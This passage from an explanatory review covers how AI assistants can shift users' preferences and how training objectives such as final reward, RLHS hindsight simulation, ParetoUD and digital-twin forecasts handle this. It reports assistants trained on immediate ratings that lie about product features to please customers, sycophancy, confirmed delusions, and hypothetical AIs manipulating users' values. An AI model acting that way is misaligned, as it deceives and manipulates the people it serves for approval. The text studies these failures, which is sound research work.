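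The scores leave out how the change comes about, a problem Chwang also could not resolve in the case of brainwashing. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their model. A person can score the AI's actions, but she can't directly score being turned from one kind of person into another. She therefore has no straightforward way to express that she likes who she has become but resents how the AI changed her.

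### Is this how developers train chatbots?

Companies commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare responses and pick the better one, developers fit a model that predicts those choices, and training pushes the chatbot towards responses that the model rates highly. Carroll and colleagues think this method resembles final reward because raters judge a response after reading it. On their interpretation, each token (a word or part of one) is a step that can slightly shift the rater's view, and the rater scores the whole response from the final state, θ_H. Raters can therefore prefer a response because it flatters them, sounds authoritative or hides information. Carroll and colleagues see this as consistent with the sycophancy and deception that other researchers have found in language models.

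The comparison is loose, as they admit. It requires each rater to approach every response in the same state, unaffected by the previous one. The more general argument also assumes that the AI can tell what cognitive state a person is in, that people in the same state change in the same way, and that training covers enough kinds of people. Where these assumptions fail, the learned score blends ratings from people in many different states and doesn't represent anyone's final judgment. The comparison also depends on the time step. If a step is a whole turn of conversation, the same training looks like a "myopic" objective, which counts only the next score.

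The raters are usually not the users, so the AI's direct incentive is to win over a rater within one response. This might carry over to users, but Carroll and colleagues leave that to future work. Their thought experiments prove that certain failures are possible, but measuring how much AI systems change people requires experiments on persuasion.

A developer could get much closer to final reward by asking users for one rating at the end of each long conversation and training on that. Doing this with personal assistants that remember their users for months would come even closer. Asking users to rate after they have seen real or simulated consequences would correct some of their mistakes about what happened, but the AI would already have changed them.

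### Adding limits to the final judgment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will shape what people want and try to set rules for how. The workshop paper offers a mathematical sketch and no experiments. It separates a person's beliefs, b_t, from her preferences, θ_t, and the AI's action from the way the interface presents information and choices. The AI estimates the person's true well-being over the whole trajectory, τ, and tries to improve it, but may use only policies that satisfy certain constraints, which Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences.

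The one closest to a forecast of later approval is reflective endorsement. Let T be the final step and θ_T the person's preferences at that point. D(τ; θ_T) measures how dissatisfied she is, looking back from θ_T. It is high if she would prefer some readily available revision of what happened, and low if she stably endorses it. A policy is admissible only if

D(τ; θ_T) < ε

where ε is the amount of dissatisfaction that the developer will tolerate.

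This improves on final reward in one respect. Once dissatisfaction is below the limit, the AI gains nothing from pushing approval higher, so the constraint doesn't reward converting Bob. But it doesn't prevent the conversion either, because the converted Bob would not revise anything. If the AI's preferred plan would leave someone dissatisfied, it can meet the constraint by changing the plan or by changing the person until she no longer minds. Kanwal and Tran therefore depend heavily on their other constraints to prevent the AI from changing people this way.

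One of them, bounded influence, compares the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy with her expected preferences under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention. The distance between the two must stay under one limit at any time, and the sum of the distances over the whole period must stay under a second limit. This would stop an AI from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist in a single step, if someone sets the limits low enough.

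Suppose, using invented numbers, that 0 means Alice cares about her health as much as she would have without the assistant, and 1 means she has stopped caring. The assistant moves her by 0.1 a week, and the limit is 0.3. Kanwal and Tran describe this as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it caps the total distance from the baseline, so the slow drift exceeds it in the fourth week. That seems a stronger and better protection than a speed limit. The budget is odder. If Alice stays at 0.3 for a year, she uses up 0.3 × 52 = 15.6 units of it, even if the assistant stopped influencing her long ago. A therapy app that produced a lasting recovery would likewise use up more of its budget every week. Averaging can also hide influence. If a news feed is equally likely to push someone to the far left or the far right, her expected position may not move at all, and the measured influence would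 be close to zero.

Kanwal and Tran's constraint on false belief, which they call epistemic integrity, deals with Bob more directly. For every belief that helps form a person's preferences, the expected factual error must not grow from one step to the next. Converting Bob presumably means getting him to believe false things, so the constraint forbids it however pleased he is afterwards. It protects Alice less. The assistant would break the rule by telling her that fast food is harmless, but it could help her to care less without breaking it, as long as her beliefs stayed as accurate as before. They sensibly limit the rule to factual error and exclude moral disagreement, but as a result it does not cover changes in what a person values.

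They add two more constraints. Inner coherence limits conflict between a person's layers of preference, such as her short-term wants and her long-term commitments. Alice's conflict ends when she gives up on her health, so this constraint might even favour what the assistant did. Empowerment under uncertainty means that the less confident an AI is about what someone wants, the more it should keep her options open. That would help Alice, at least while the assistant is unsure which of her requests to follow.

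Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that they leave most of the hard choices open, including how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure distance or dissatisfaction, where to set the tolerances, and which baseline to use. They suggest that the right baseline for an educational AI may be a human tutor, and they concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where someone's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. For reflective endorsement, they don't specify which parts of the past a person may imagine revising. If she can revise only the results, the constraint measures outcome approval. To measure later endorsement, she must be able to say that she would have kept the result but changed what the AI did to her. They also leave open when to judge, and mention a window of time as an alternative to a fixed final step.

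### An idealised judge

Another response is to take the judgment away from any version of the person that the AI can produce. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a goal called coherent extrapolated volition. An AI would aim at what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. Yudkowsky meant this for humanity collectively, but Carroll and colleagues apply the idea to one person. In their terms it is a "privileged reward" objective, which scores every step by a single chosen state, θ*:

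the sum over all steps of R(t; θ*)

Converting Bob doesn't change θ*, so it can't improve the AI's score. The AI leaves Bob alone if the idealised Bob would reject the conspiracy theories, and it nudges Diana if the idealised Diana would welcome the nudge. This treats the two cases differently, as most people want, but only because someone has put the right answer into θ*.

The main difficulty is finding out what θ* contains. Carroll and colleagues consider two routes. One is to infer it from people's actual choices by correcting for bias, but other researchers have shown that behaviour alone doesn't in general reveal both a person's biases and her preferences. The other is to put the person into the ideal state and ask her, which nobody can do. The philosopher Roderick Firth, who defended a similar ideal observer, thought it would have to be omniscient. Kanwal and Tran's reflective endorsement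 relies instead on the judgment of a real person, who can be asked but whom the AI can change, as it couldn't change an ideal judge.

An ordinary endorsement forecast is tested when, for example, the user whose assistant held back her resignation letter wakes up and says what she thinks. But no one becomes her idealised self, so an AI could be wrong about θ* indefinitely without any complaint that would prove it. Relying on θ* is still relying on hypothetical consent, and as with Enoch's salt, an AI may not use that to override a decision that is Alice's to make.

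Even a well-chosen θ* can lead the AI to act against what the real person comes to want. If the privileged judge is Derek with his ambition intact, the AI will push the real Derek into poetry and turn him into someone who hates it.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, organises the company's guidance for its models around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the company's explanation of each value, and none makes a person's later approval the test. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which seems to count against soothing Alice out of her worries. Faithfulness to human intent is harder to apply to her, because she has had two intentions. Under the update, models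 should use past conversations and memories as evidence of what people want, so her first request would still carry some weight.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Alice's case is difficult, and he complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

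Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. The company calls it a crucial part of training that directly shapes the model's behaviour, and warns that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it. A written standard has an advantage over a human judge here because nothing an AI says to Bob will change the text. But someone at the company has to write it, and deciding what it should say about Alice involves the same moral choice as picking θ*.

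### What the other objectives cost

Scoring the AI by the person's initial preferences instead gives the right answer for Bob if he starts out as his ordinary self. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences, the AI will keep him one. If he recovers, the AI will turn him back into one, because it still scores everything by his initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Their more realistic example is Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that optimises for his initial preferences may encourage those patterns even if he would have come to question them without it. Asking him again later might not help, because the AI may have kept his preferences from changing.

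Initial reward doesn't stop an AI from changing people either. The ambitious Derek wants to be a poet, so the AI makes him one and keeps encouraging him. The new Derek scores his life at −10 at every step.

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which requires unanimity. A policy is acceptable only if every possible version of the person would rate it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. The AI then picks an acceptable policy that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. Carroll and colleagues compare this with the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal for judging nudges, which are small changes governments and firms make to how choices are presented in order to steer people. Other writers had suggested that a nudge is legitimate if the person thinks afterwards that it made her better off. Pettigrew wanted her to agree both before and after, since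 a manipulative nudge can produce the later opinion.

Sometimes unanimity leaves room to act. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI could persuade Taylor to do either. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but both of them, and the Taylor who is stuck now, think that either career beats staying stuck. So the AI may push Taylor towards one. In most of the other examples only inaction passes:

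| Objective | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Converts him, from three steps | Leaves him alone | Nudges her, from three steps |
| Final reward | Converts him | Makes him a poet until the last step | Nudges her |
| Initial reward | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Leaves her on the couch |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her on the couch |

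When Diana is tired, she can veto the trainer she would later thank. Kanwal and Tran object that a rule like this would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. They are likely right, since some possible version of a person will object to almost anything. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback and say that if an AI has no unambiguously good action available, its developers might ask whether to build it at all.

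For many products it isn't clear what inaction would be. A personal trainer can stay silent, but a news feed has to put something at the top. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction because a site ranked by its readers' votes would show it by default, and they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. Ordinary news will also shift a reader's preferences, so the feed's designers already influence her when they choose the baseline.

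## Ratings given now and ratings given with hindsight

People can also approve of bad advice without having changed, because they don't yet know how it will turn out. A shopper who rates a store's chatbot at the end of the chat hasn't yet unpacked the television she asked it about. If the chatbot told her the television had a feature it lacks, she will probably give a high rating now and would give a low one next week. Developers who train on the rating she gives now will reward the false claim.

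Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to train on something closer to a rating given with hindsight. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a language model simulates the consequences of the advice, and an evaluator rates the advice after seeing them, so no one has to act on it or wait for real results.

### How hindsight simulation works

The training data come from simulated consultations, such as shopping trips. Each trip has four steps:

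1. The assistant advises. A language model playing the customer asks about three products, and the assistant answers.
2. The customer buys one of the products or none of them.
3. A world model, which is a language model that predicts what happens next, generates the outcome. For example, the television that the customer bought turns out not to have the resolution she needed.
4. An evaluator who knows both the conversation and the outcome judges the service. In practice, the evaluator compares visits to two stores and picks the better one.

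Developers then train the assistant to give the kind of advice that evaluators preferred. If they leave out the simulated outcome, the evaluator has to guess it, and the guess depends partly on what the assistant said. Liang and colleagues treat both kinds of rating as expected values of the same quantity, U(θ):

Immediate rating = E[U(θ)], using the customer's beliefs about the world

Hindsight rating = E[U(θ)], using the world model's beliefs about the world

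U is how well things go for the customer after the conversation, and θ is her preferences. The beliefs are about facts such as which televisions have 8K resolution, a very sharp picture standard. An assistant can raise the immediate rating by finding her a better television or by making her too hopeful about a bad one. False hope alone doesn't raise the hindsight rating, because it doesn't affect the world model. This holds only if the world model's prompt leaves out the conversation. Otherwise the assistant might learn to make claims that the world model would treat as facts.

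The world model doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, since its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant tells the customer. But they can still do harm. If the world model overrated extended warranties, the assistant would learn to sell them, and exaggerating what they cover might help.

The simulation also has to run far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that if an evaluator compares two policies by their first N steps, the measured difference can be wrong by at most

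γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible rewards at a single step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later steps lose weight. If γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a whole future is worth at most 10, and the possible error is 9 with no hindsight, about 3.1 after 10 steps and about 0.05 after 50. The proof assumes that the person's preferences stay the same while she waits. Under that assumption, a later verdict is always at least as reliable as an earlier one, which would settle when she should judge.

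### The shopping experiments

Liang and colleagues trained two small open models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as assistants in an online shop, a restaurant guide and a course-advice service. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer, the evaluator and the world. For each service they collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and generated 1,200 more examples for testing. Every scenario offers three options, each with a price and eight features. The assistant can see the full list, but the customer has to ask. Sometimes the list doesn't specify a feature, so an honest assistant has to say it doesn't know.

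They measured the result with a score that they call true utility:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if she buys something that fails her requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest option that meets the requirement, divided by the price she paid

In one scenario, the customer needs an 8K television and wants the cheapest one. Options A and C both have 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438 respectively. Option B costs $1,010, with no resolution specified. Buying C scores 1 and buying A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. After training on immediate ratings, Llama-2-7B told the customer that B was the cheapest 8K set, and she bought it. After training with hindsight, it recommended C. In another scenario, none of the televisions had 8K. The version trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the hindsight version said that none did.

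The averages for Llama-2-7B in the shop show the same thing. Two common training methods are DPO, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and PPO, in which the assistant keeps producing new answers and a model of the evaluator's preferences scores them.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
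| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose and utility fell. By the end, customers rated the PPO assistant about 4.9 out of 5 but would have been better off buying nothing. PPO probably did more damage than DPO because it lets the assistant search for new ways to please the evaluator. Hindsight training lowered satisfaction to about 3.8 out of 5 and raised utility to 0.18, which is positive, though the advice was still not very good. When Liang and colleagues used the small assistant itself as the world model, utility under PPO was 0.12. This supports their claim that a rather poor simulator can remove most of the problem.

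In the restaurant and course experiments with Llama-3-8B, training on immediate ratings again raised satisfaction and lowered utility, and hindsight training again raised utility substantially. The training also had some effect outside these tasks. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings in the shop, and 0.50 after hindsight training in the shop.

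In most of these experiments the evaluator had only "partial hindsight": she learned about the product she bought but not about the others. Liang and colleagues report a case where this went wrong. A customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both have them, but A costs $950 and B costs $770. The hindsight-trained assistant told her that only A met her requirement, so she bought it. The racks do adjust, and she has no reason to complain unless she finds out about B. This is the gap that Howard found in Predictive Glad: the customer judges the choice she made without a forecast for the alternative. Liang and colleagues also tested "oracle hindsight", in which the evaluator gets all the information. This is easy to provide for a list of three dishwashers, but for the user with the resignation letter, somebody would have to simulate the life in which the assistant had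 sent it.

A hindsight rating can also reward an assistant for misleading someone to her benefit. Suppose the assistant steers the customer away from an unsuitable dishwasher by falsely claiming that it has sold out. She buys a suitable one, learns that the racks adjust and rates the service highly. Her rating is outcome approval. The evaluators would have to tell her about the lie as well as the racks to find out whether she endorses what the assistant did.

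### The human study

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online. Each saw a list of products with hidden features and received a requirement, such as 8K resolution. They could ask the chatbot about that feature or the price, and it gave answers the researchers had generated in advance. Half the participants used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it, which gave the regret rate.

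| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots and slightly preferred the worse one. For people who used the hindsight-trained version, early satisfaction was a fair guide to how well they had done, but for the others the two were not significantly correlated.

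However, the stakes were very low. Participants earned $1.10 for about five minutes and did not receive a television. Those who bought nothing got no further information, so if the chatbot had wrongly discouraged them from buying a suitable product, they never found out. The training also relied on simulated evaluators. In a separate check of ten scenarios, these evaluators always preferred the same store as most human participants, but *PRISM-X* (2026), a set of experiments on personalised AI, found that simulated users were more sycophantic and more similar to one another than real people.

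### When the customer changes her mind

Both expected values above contain the same θ because Liang and colleagues define the customer's utility by one set of preferences and use it to score everything that happens to her afterwards. In their definitions, the conversation can change her beliefs, emotions and attention, but not what she fundamentally wants. The experiments also keep preferences fixed. The simulated customer's instructions include an "absolute requirement", and the researchers gave the human participants theirs.

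A real customer might not hold on to hers. An assistant could persuade her that only snobs care about resolution and that what she really wants is an enormous screen. She then buys a huge 4K television, learns exactly what she has bought and gives the assistant 5 out of 5. By her original requirement the purchase scores −1. Hindsight can't correct her rating, because she isn't mistaken about any fact. (It may even have been good advice, which is the same difficulty as with Bob and Diana.)

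The assistant in Carroll and colleagues' example could fail Alice, who asked for help with her diet, in two ways. It could tell her that a takeaway meal is low in salt when it isn't. If she rated the assistant after her next blood test, she would mark it down for that. Or it could soothe her until she no longer minded about her health, and then a bad blood test might not lower her rating. With real users whose preferences shift, hindsight feedback becomes very close to the final-reward objective. Scoring the outcome by what Alice wanted on the first day would avoid the second failure, but it would cause reward lock-in.

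Preferences can shift even when nobody intends it. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people consulted a language model whose instructions named no values and told it to leave the recommendation to them. Their priorities still moved towards personal concerns. The shift was strongest immediately after the conversation and had receded by the next task, and the paper suggests reassessing people's values after a delay. When a shift is this brief, real waiting has an advantage over simulation, because a person who rates the advice a week later has had time to return to her usual priorities, while one who reads about a simulated week may still be influenced by the chat.

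### A million and a half conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues looked for these effects in real users' conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as most coding help, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest. Since a single conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values, the grades mostly measure the potential for distortion. A separate "actualised" label requires some evidence that distortion occurred.

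| Type of distortion | A severe case | Rate of severe potential | Actualised cases | What the actualised label requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% | The user adopts or deepens a false belief |
| Value judgment | The user systematically hands moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | None found | The user takes on a value from Claude and later regrets or disowns it |
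| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% | The user acts because of Claude and regrets it |

Milder cases were much more common, between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Users usually asked for this kind of help, such as when they asked Claude whether a partner was manipulative or had it write a message for them to send, and they rarely objected to the answer.

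To measure approval, Sharma and colleagues used a different sample of about 560,000 conversations, from October 2024 to November 2025, that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Overall, 79.8 per cent were thumbs up. The rate was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and this held for all three types. In conversations where distortion was labelled as actualised, the rate was well below the baseline if the distortion involved a value judgment or an action, but above it if the distortion involved a false belief.

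The low ratings don't show how people who act on an AI's advice generally feel afterwards, even though this looks like the television experiment with real people, who approve at first and object once they have lived with the result. Anthropic describes it in roughly this way, as a reversal among users who appeared to have acted on what Claude gave them, but the action label requires regret as well as action. It leaves out anyone who followed Claude's advice and was delighted. The users who received it had told Claude something like "you made me do stupid things", so it isn't surprising that they also click thumbs down.

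### Why false beliefs kept their good ratings

The way the label is defined also explains part of the exception. A user can count as a case of actualised reality distortion without regretting anything, and the classifier's instructions give "thanks for opening my eyes" as an example of the evidence to look for. Users selected partly for their gratitude will tend to give high ratings.

A more worrying explanation is that people who still hold a false belief don't know it is false, so they have no reason to blame the conversation that gave it to them. In cases described by Sharma and colleagues, users came to believe in elaborate conspiracies. Some cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and some lost money or damaged their health. Most kept believing. They had lived through real consequences, which no simulation can offer, but apparently they didn't see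 them as evidence against the belief. For example, a man who accuses his sister of spying on him may take her silence afterwards as proof.

The buyers in Liang and colleagues' study could correct themselves because the researchers told them plainly whether the television had 8K, and the buyers had no reason to doubt it. Hindsight would help the man who believes his sister is spying only if the simulated outcome included the fact that she wasn't, and he accepted it. An evaluator who doesn't share his belief could judge the advice better than he can. Using that evaluator's ratings might be a good way to train an assistant, but they wouldn't show that the man himself endorses the advice.

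### What the ratings and labels leave out

The Claude study compares ratings of different conversations, probably mostly by different people, rather than ratings of the same conversation before and after the user found out how the advice turned out. Users also choose whether to rate, and are more likely to when a conversation is unusually good or bad. A user who sent the message, regretted it and never came back contributes neither a thumbs down nor a label. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat their counts of actualised cases as a likely lower bound.

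The ratings also don't show what users would have thought of a different answer. A user who gives a thumbs up to a message Claude wrote for her might have been just as satisfied if Claude had first asked what she wanted to say.

Some of the higher approval of conversations flagged for distortion potential may be due to timing rather than distortion, because Sharma and colleagues compared them with one baseline for the whole period. Thumbs-up rates rose from 72.8 per cent in December 2024 to 83.7 per cent in October 2025, and flagged conversations became more common over roughly the same period. They were therefore more likely to come from months when users gave higher ratings overall.

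The classifiers are also imperfect. On 50 conversations that a person had also graded, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same severity level as the person 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. For actualised value distortion, the researchers couldn't find any genuine examples on which to check the classifier, so the low approval ratings in that category deserve very little weight.

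It is also uncertain how much users' approval influences training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, the kind used to score an assistant's responses during training, on 360 invented conversations designed to tempt an assistant into taking over. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses had little effect on how often the chosen response was disempowering, even though the preference model was trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. That training probably made the model less likely to reward flattery than raw thumbs-up data would be.

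### Asking again after the event

The most direct test is to ask the same person twice, but this is slow because the results of financial, dietary or career advice may take a long time to arrive, as *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out. A quicker substitute is to ask people to think ahead. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), participants ranked six replies twice, once by what the person asking would most want to receive now and once by what would help most in the longer run. Separating the two questions is sensible, but the second ranking is still a forecast, and an assistant that makes people too hopeful could influence it.

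*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) reports ratings from a first session and from a follow-up two weeks later. In the first session, participants gave an AI chatbot an average of 6.83 when asked whether they would recommend it, against 4.73 for the control condition. By the follow-up, the chatbot's lead over the control had shrunk from 0.86 standard deviations to 0.32. The AI helped people make progress towards their goals, so the smaller lead doesn't necessarily mean that the help was bad, and the novelty may have worn off.

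Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE to collect second ratings of everyday chatbot conversations. Suppose someone asks a chatbot where to go on holiday. BITE prompts her to rate the conversation when it ends. If a booking confirmation later arrives in her email, BITE prompts her to say whether the conversation influenced her decision and whether she would now rate the conversation differently. Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and 71 led to a second rating.

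Ratings of trust and relevance changed most. Most changes in trust were downward, and participants attributed them to checking other sources and revisiting their options rather than to the passage of time. This fits the shopping experiments, but with eight people and a p-value of 0.045 it is weak evidence. The other 111 conversations have no second rating, perhaps because nothing came of the advice or because BITE didn't detect the result. A related event also doesn't prove that the person followed the advice. BITE records both ratings, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues don't treat the later one as the correct one. Anyone who trains an assistant on them will have to decide how much weight to give each.

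## Models that predict what one person will say

The simulated evaluators in the shopping experiments represented customers in general. An assistant deciding whether to hold one user's resignation letter needs to know what she will think, and other people's opinions may be a poor guide if she is unusual. Doctors have a similar problem with patients who can't speak for themselves, and there is a detailed proposal for predicting a particular patient's choices.

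### A model of one patient's wishes

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman with a severe brain injury after a cardiac arrest. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted. Doctors usually ask relatives for a "substituted judgment", the choice the patient would make if she could. When it is unclear which treatment is medically right, relatives identify that choice only slightly better than chance.

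In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical aid called the Patient Preference Predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, its developers would survey many people about hypothetical treatments and look for correlations between their choices and traits such as age, education and religion. They could then estimate what someone with S's traits would most likely choose. Critics objected that this ignores S's own values and reasons.

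Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, responded with a personalised version, the P4. Developers would fine-tune (further train) a large language model on text by or about S, such as emails, health records and answers to questionnaires about treatment. Doctors and relatives could then ask the model which treatment she would choose, how much say she would want her family to have, and how sure she would be.

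One objection is that a machine can't appreciate a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that a husband can correctly report the wishes his wife told him last week without understanding her reasons, and nobody thinks he fails to respect her. Another objection is that S might hate the idea of a computer reading her social media posts to decide whether she lives. They accept this, and would let people choose in advance which data a P4 may use, or refuse to have one used. They also worry that doctors will rely too much on predictions that sound confident, so they suggest that the output should include the model's uncertainty.

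*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if S's emails contain clear evidence of her wishes, her family can presumably read them, and if they don't, it is unclear what the model could learn from them. This seems to leave out the possibility that a model could piece together many weak clues that no relative would have time to find, though whether it can is an empirical question.

Some early evidence comes from *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used the kind of data found in health records, and a third added richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent. That figure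 is hard to interpret without the base rate, because if 70 per cent of the participants wanted resuscitation, predicting yes for everyone would have been almost as accurate.

Even a perfect P4 would not predict later endorsement. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that it is meant to predict what the patient preferred when she was last able to decide for herself. If she recovers, her preference may be different, perhaps because the illness or the treatment has changed her. Suppose a P4 predicts that a patient would have refused an operation, the surgeons operate anyway, and she is glad afterwards. The P4 may still have been right about her earlier preference. Surveys of patients after treatment can't show whether the P4 was right, because they measure the later attitude.

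Developers can also choose other targets. In a post on a BMJ blog, the designers of a resuscitation assistant wondered whether it should predict the instruction in the patient's record, what the patient would have wanted, or what the patient and doctor would have agreed on.

### Matching the group and matching the person

Researchers outside medicine call a model of one individual a digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a twin's task as answering new questions the way that person would, and adds that no set of inputs fully captures a person.

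Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also completed surveys and played economic games for real money, and they repeated these measures two weeks later. A language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version) then received material about each person and answered as that person would, without seeing the answers it had to predict. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used American survey, the results were:

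| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Always giving the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Twin given demographic data only | 60.4% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

When asked the same questions again, people matched only 79.5 per cent of their own earlier answers, so researchers often divide a twin's score by this retest score. The best twin scores 92 per cent by this method, but always giving the most common answer scores 75 per cent. A fairer comparison measures how much a twin improves on the most common answer. The best twin closes about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the retest score.

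That is a real gain, and it partly resolves the dilemma about the P4. The interviews contained an explicit answer to only about one question in ten, but gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. However, the extra material didn't help with the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys, 0.27 with demographic data alone, and 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone.

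A set of twins can also reproduce a group's answers without telling its members apart. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) point out that shuffling the predictions for a question among the participants leaves the average and spread unchanged but gives each prediction to the wrong person. In all four public datasets they tested, the twins did worse than a simple rule that predicts each person will give the average answer of the other participants.

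One of those datasets is Twin-2K-500, in which about 2,000 people each answered more than 500 questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports an accuracy of 71.7 per cent for the twins, or about 88 per cent of the human retest score. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the evaluation, the twins reached 89 per cent of the retest score and the average-answer rule reached 92.6 per cent.

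In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes, with 1,784 people from the same dataset. Twins given each person's earlier answers had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins given only demographic data and 0.734 for a model given no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629.

The twins did better at ranking people, though still not well. Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones for each outcome. It averaged 0.20, compared with 0.145 for twins given only demographic data. They explain that ranking can improve even when accuracy doesn't. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only demographic data might predict 3 for both, which is one point off each time. Twins given more data might predict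 3 and 5, which is just as far off but puts the two people in the right order.

Ahn and colleagues looked for what the twins were missing. When the same people answered again weeks later, about 61 per cent of the variation in how far their answers departed from the average was stable. Nearly all of this stable part was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. The twins recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 per cent. By this measure, the best evidence of what the user will think of a held letter is what she thought the last time the assistant held one, and the first time it holds one there is no such evidence.

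Ahn and colleagues also found that two fine-tuned models recovered less of this individual signal than the same models did without fine-tuning. A P4 might have the same problem, although those models learned from many people's answers and a P4 would learn from one person's records.

Park and colleagues' twins were more individual. Those built from interviews and surveys agreed with the real person 73 per cent of the time and with a generic simulation 64 per cent of the time. The studies used different models, records and questions, so it is hard to tell which of these made the difference. The questions probably matter a lot, since the twins in Twin-2K-500 captured far more of what set each person apart on ten questions about support for policies than on 29 others.

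Two of Peng and colleagues' findings weaken the case for using twins to forecast later endorsement. The correlations were lower when the questions required judging something as good or bad, as endorsement does. The twins' answers were also more favorable to technology than those of the people they represented, with greater acceptance of hiring by algorithm and lower ratings of how intrusive targeted advertising is. If the same bias extends to an AI that holds back letters, twins would overestimate how many users will approve.

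### What an accuracy figure can hide

Suppose an assistant could hold letters for 1,000 people, of whom 900 would endorse the delay and 100 would object. A model that always predicts "yes" is 90 per cent accurate but identifies none of the objectors. Suppose another model flags 150 people as too likely to object, and the assistant sends their letters without delay. Of those 150, 60 would have objected to the delay and 90 would have endorsed it.

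| | Always predicts "yes" | Flags 150 people |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 87% |
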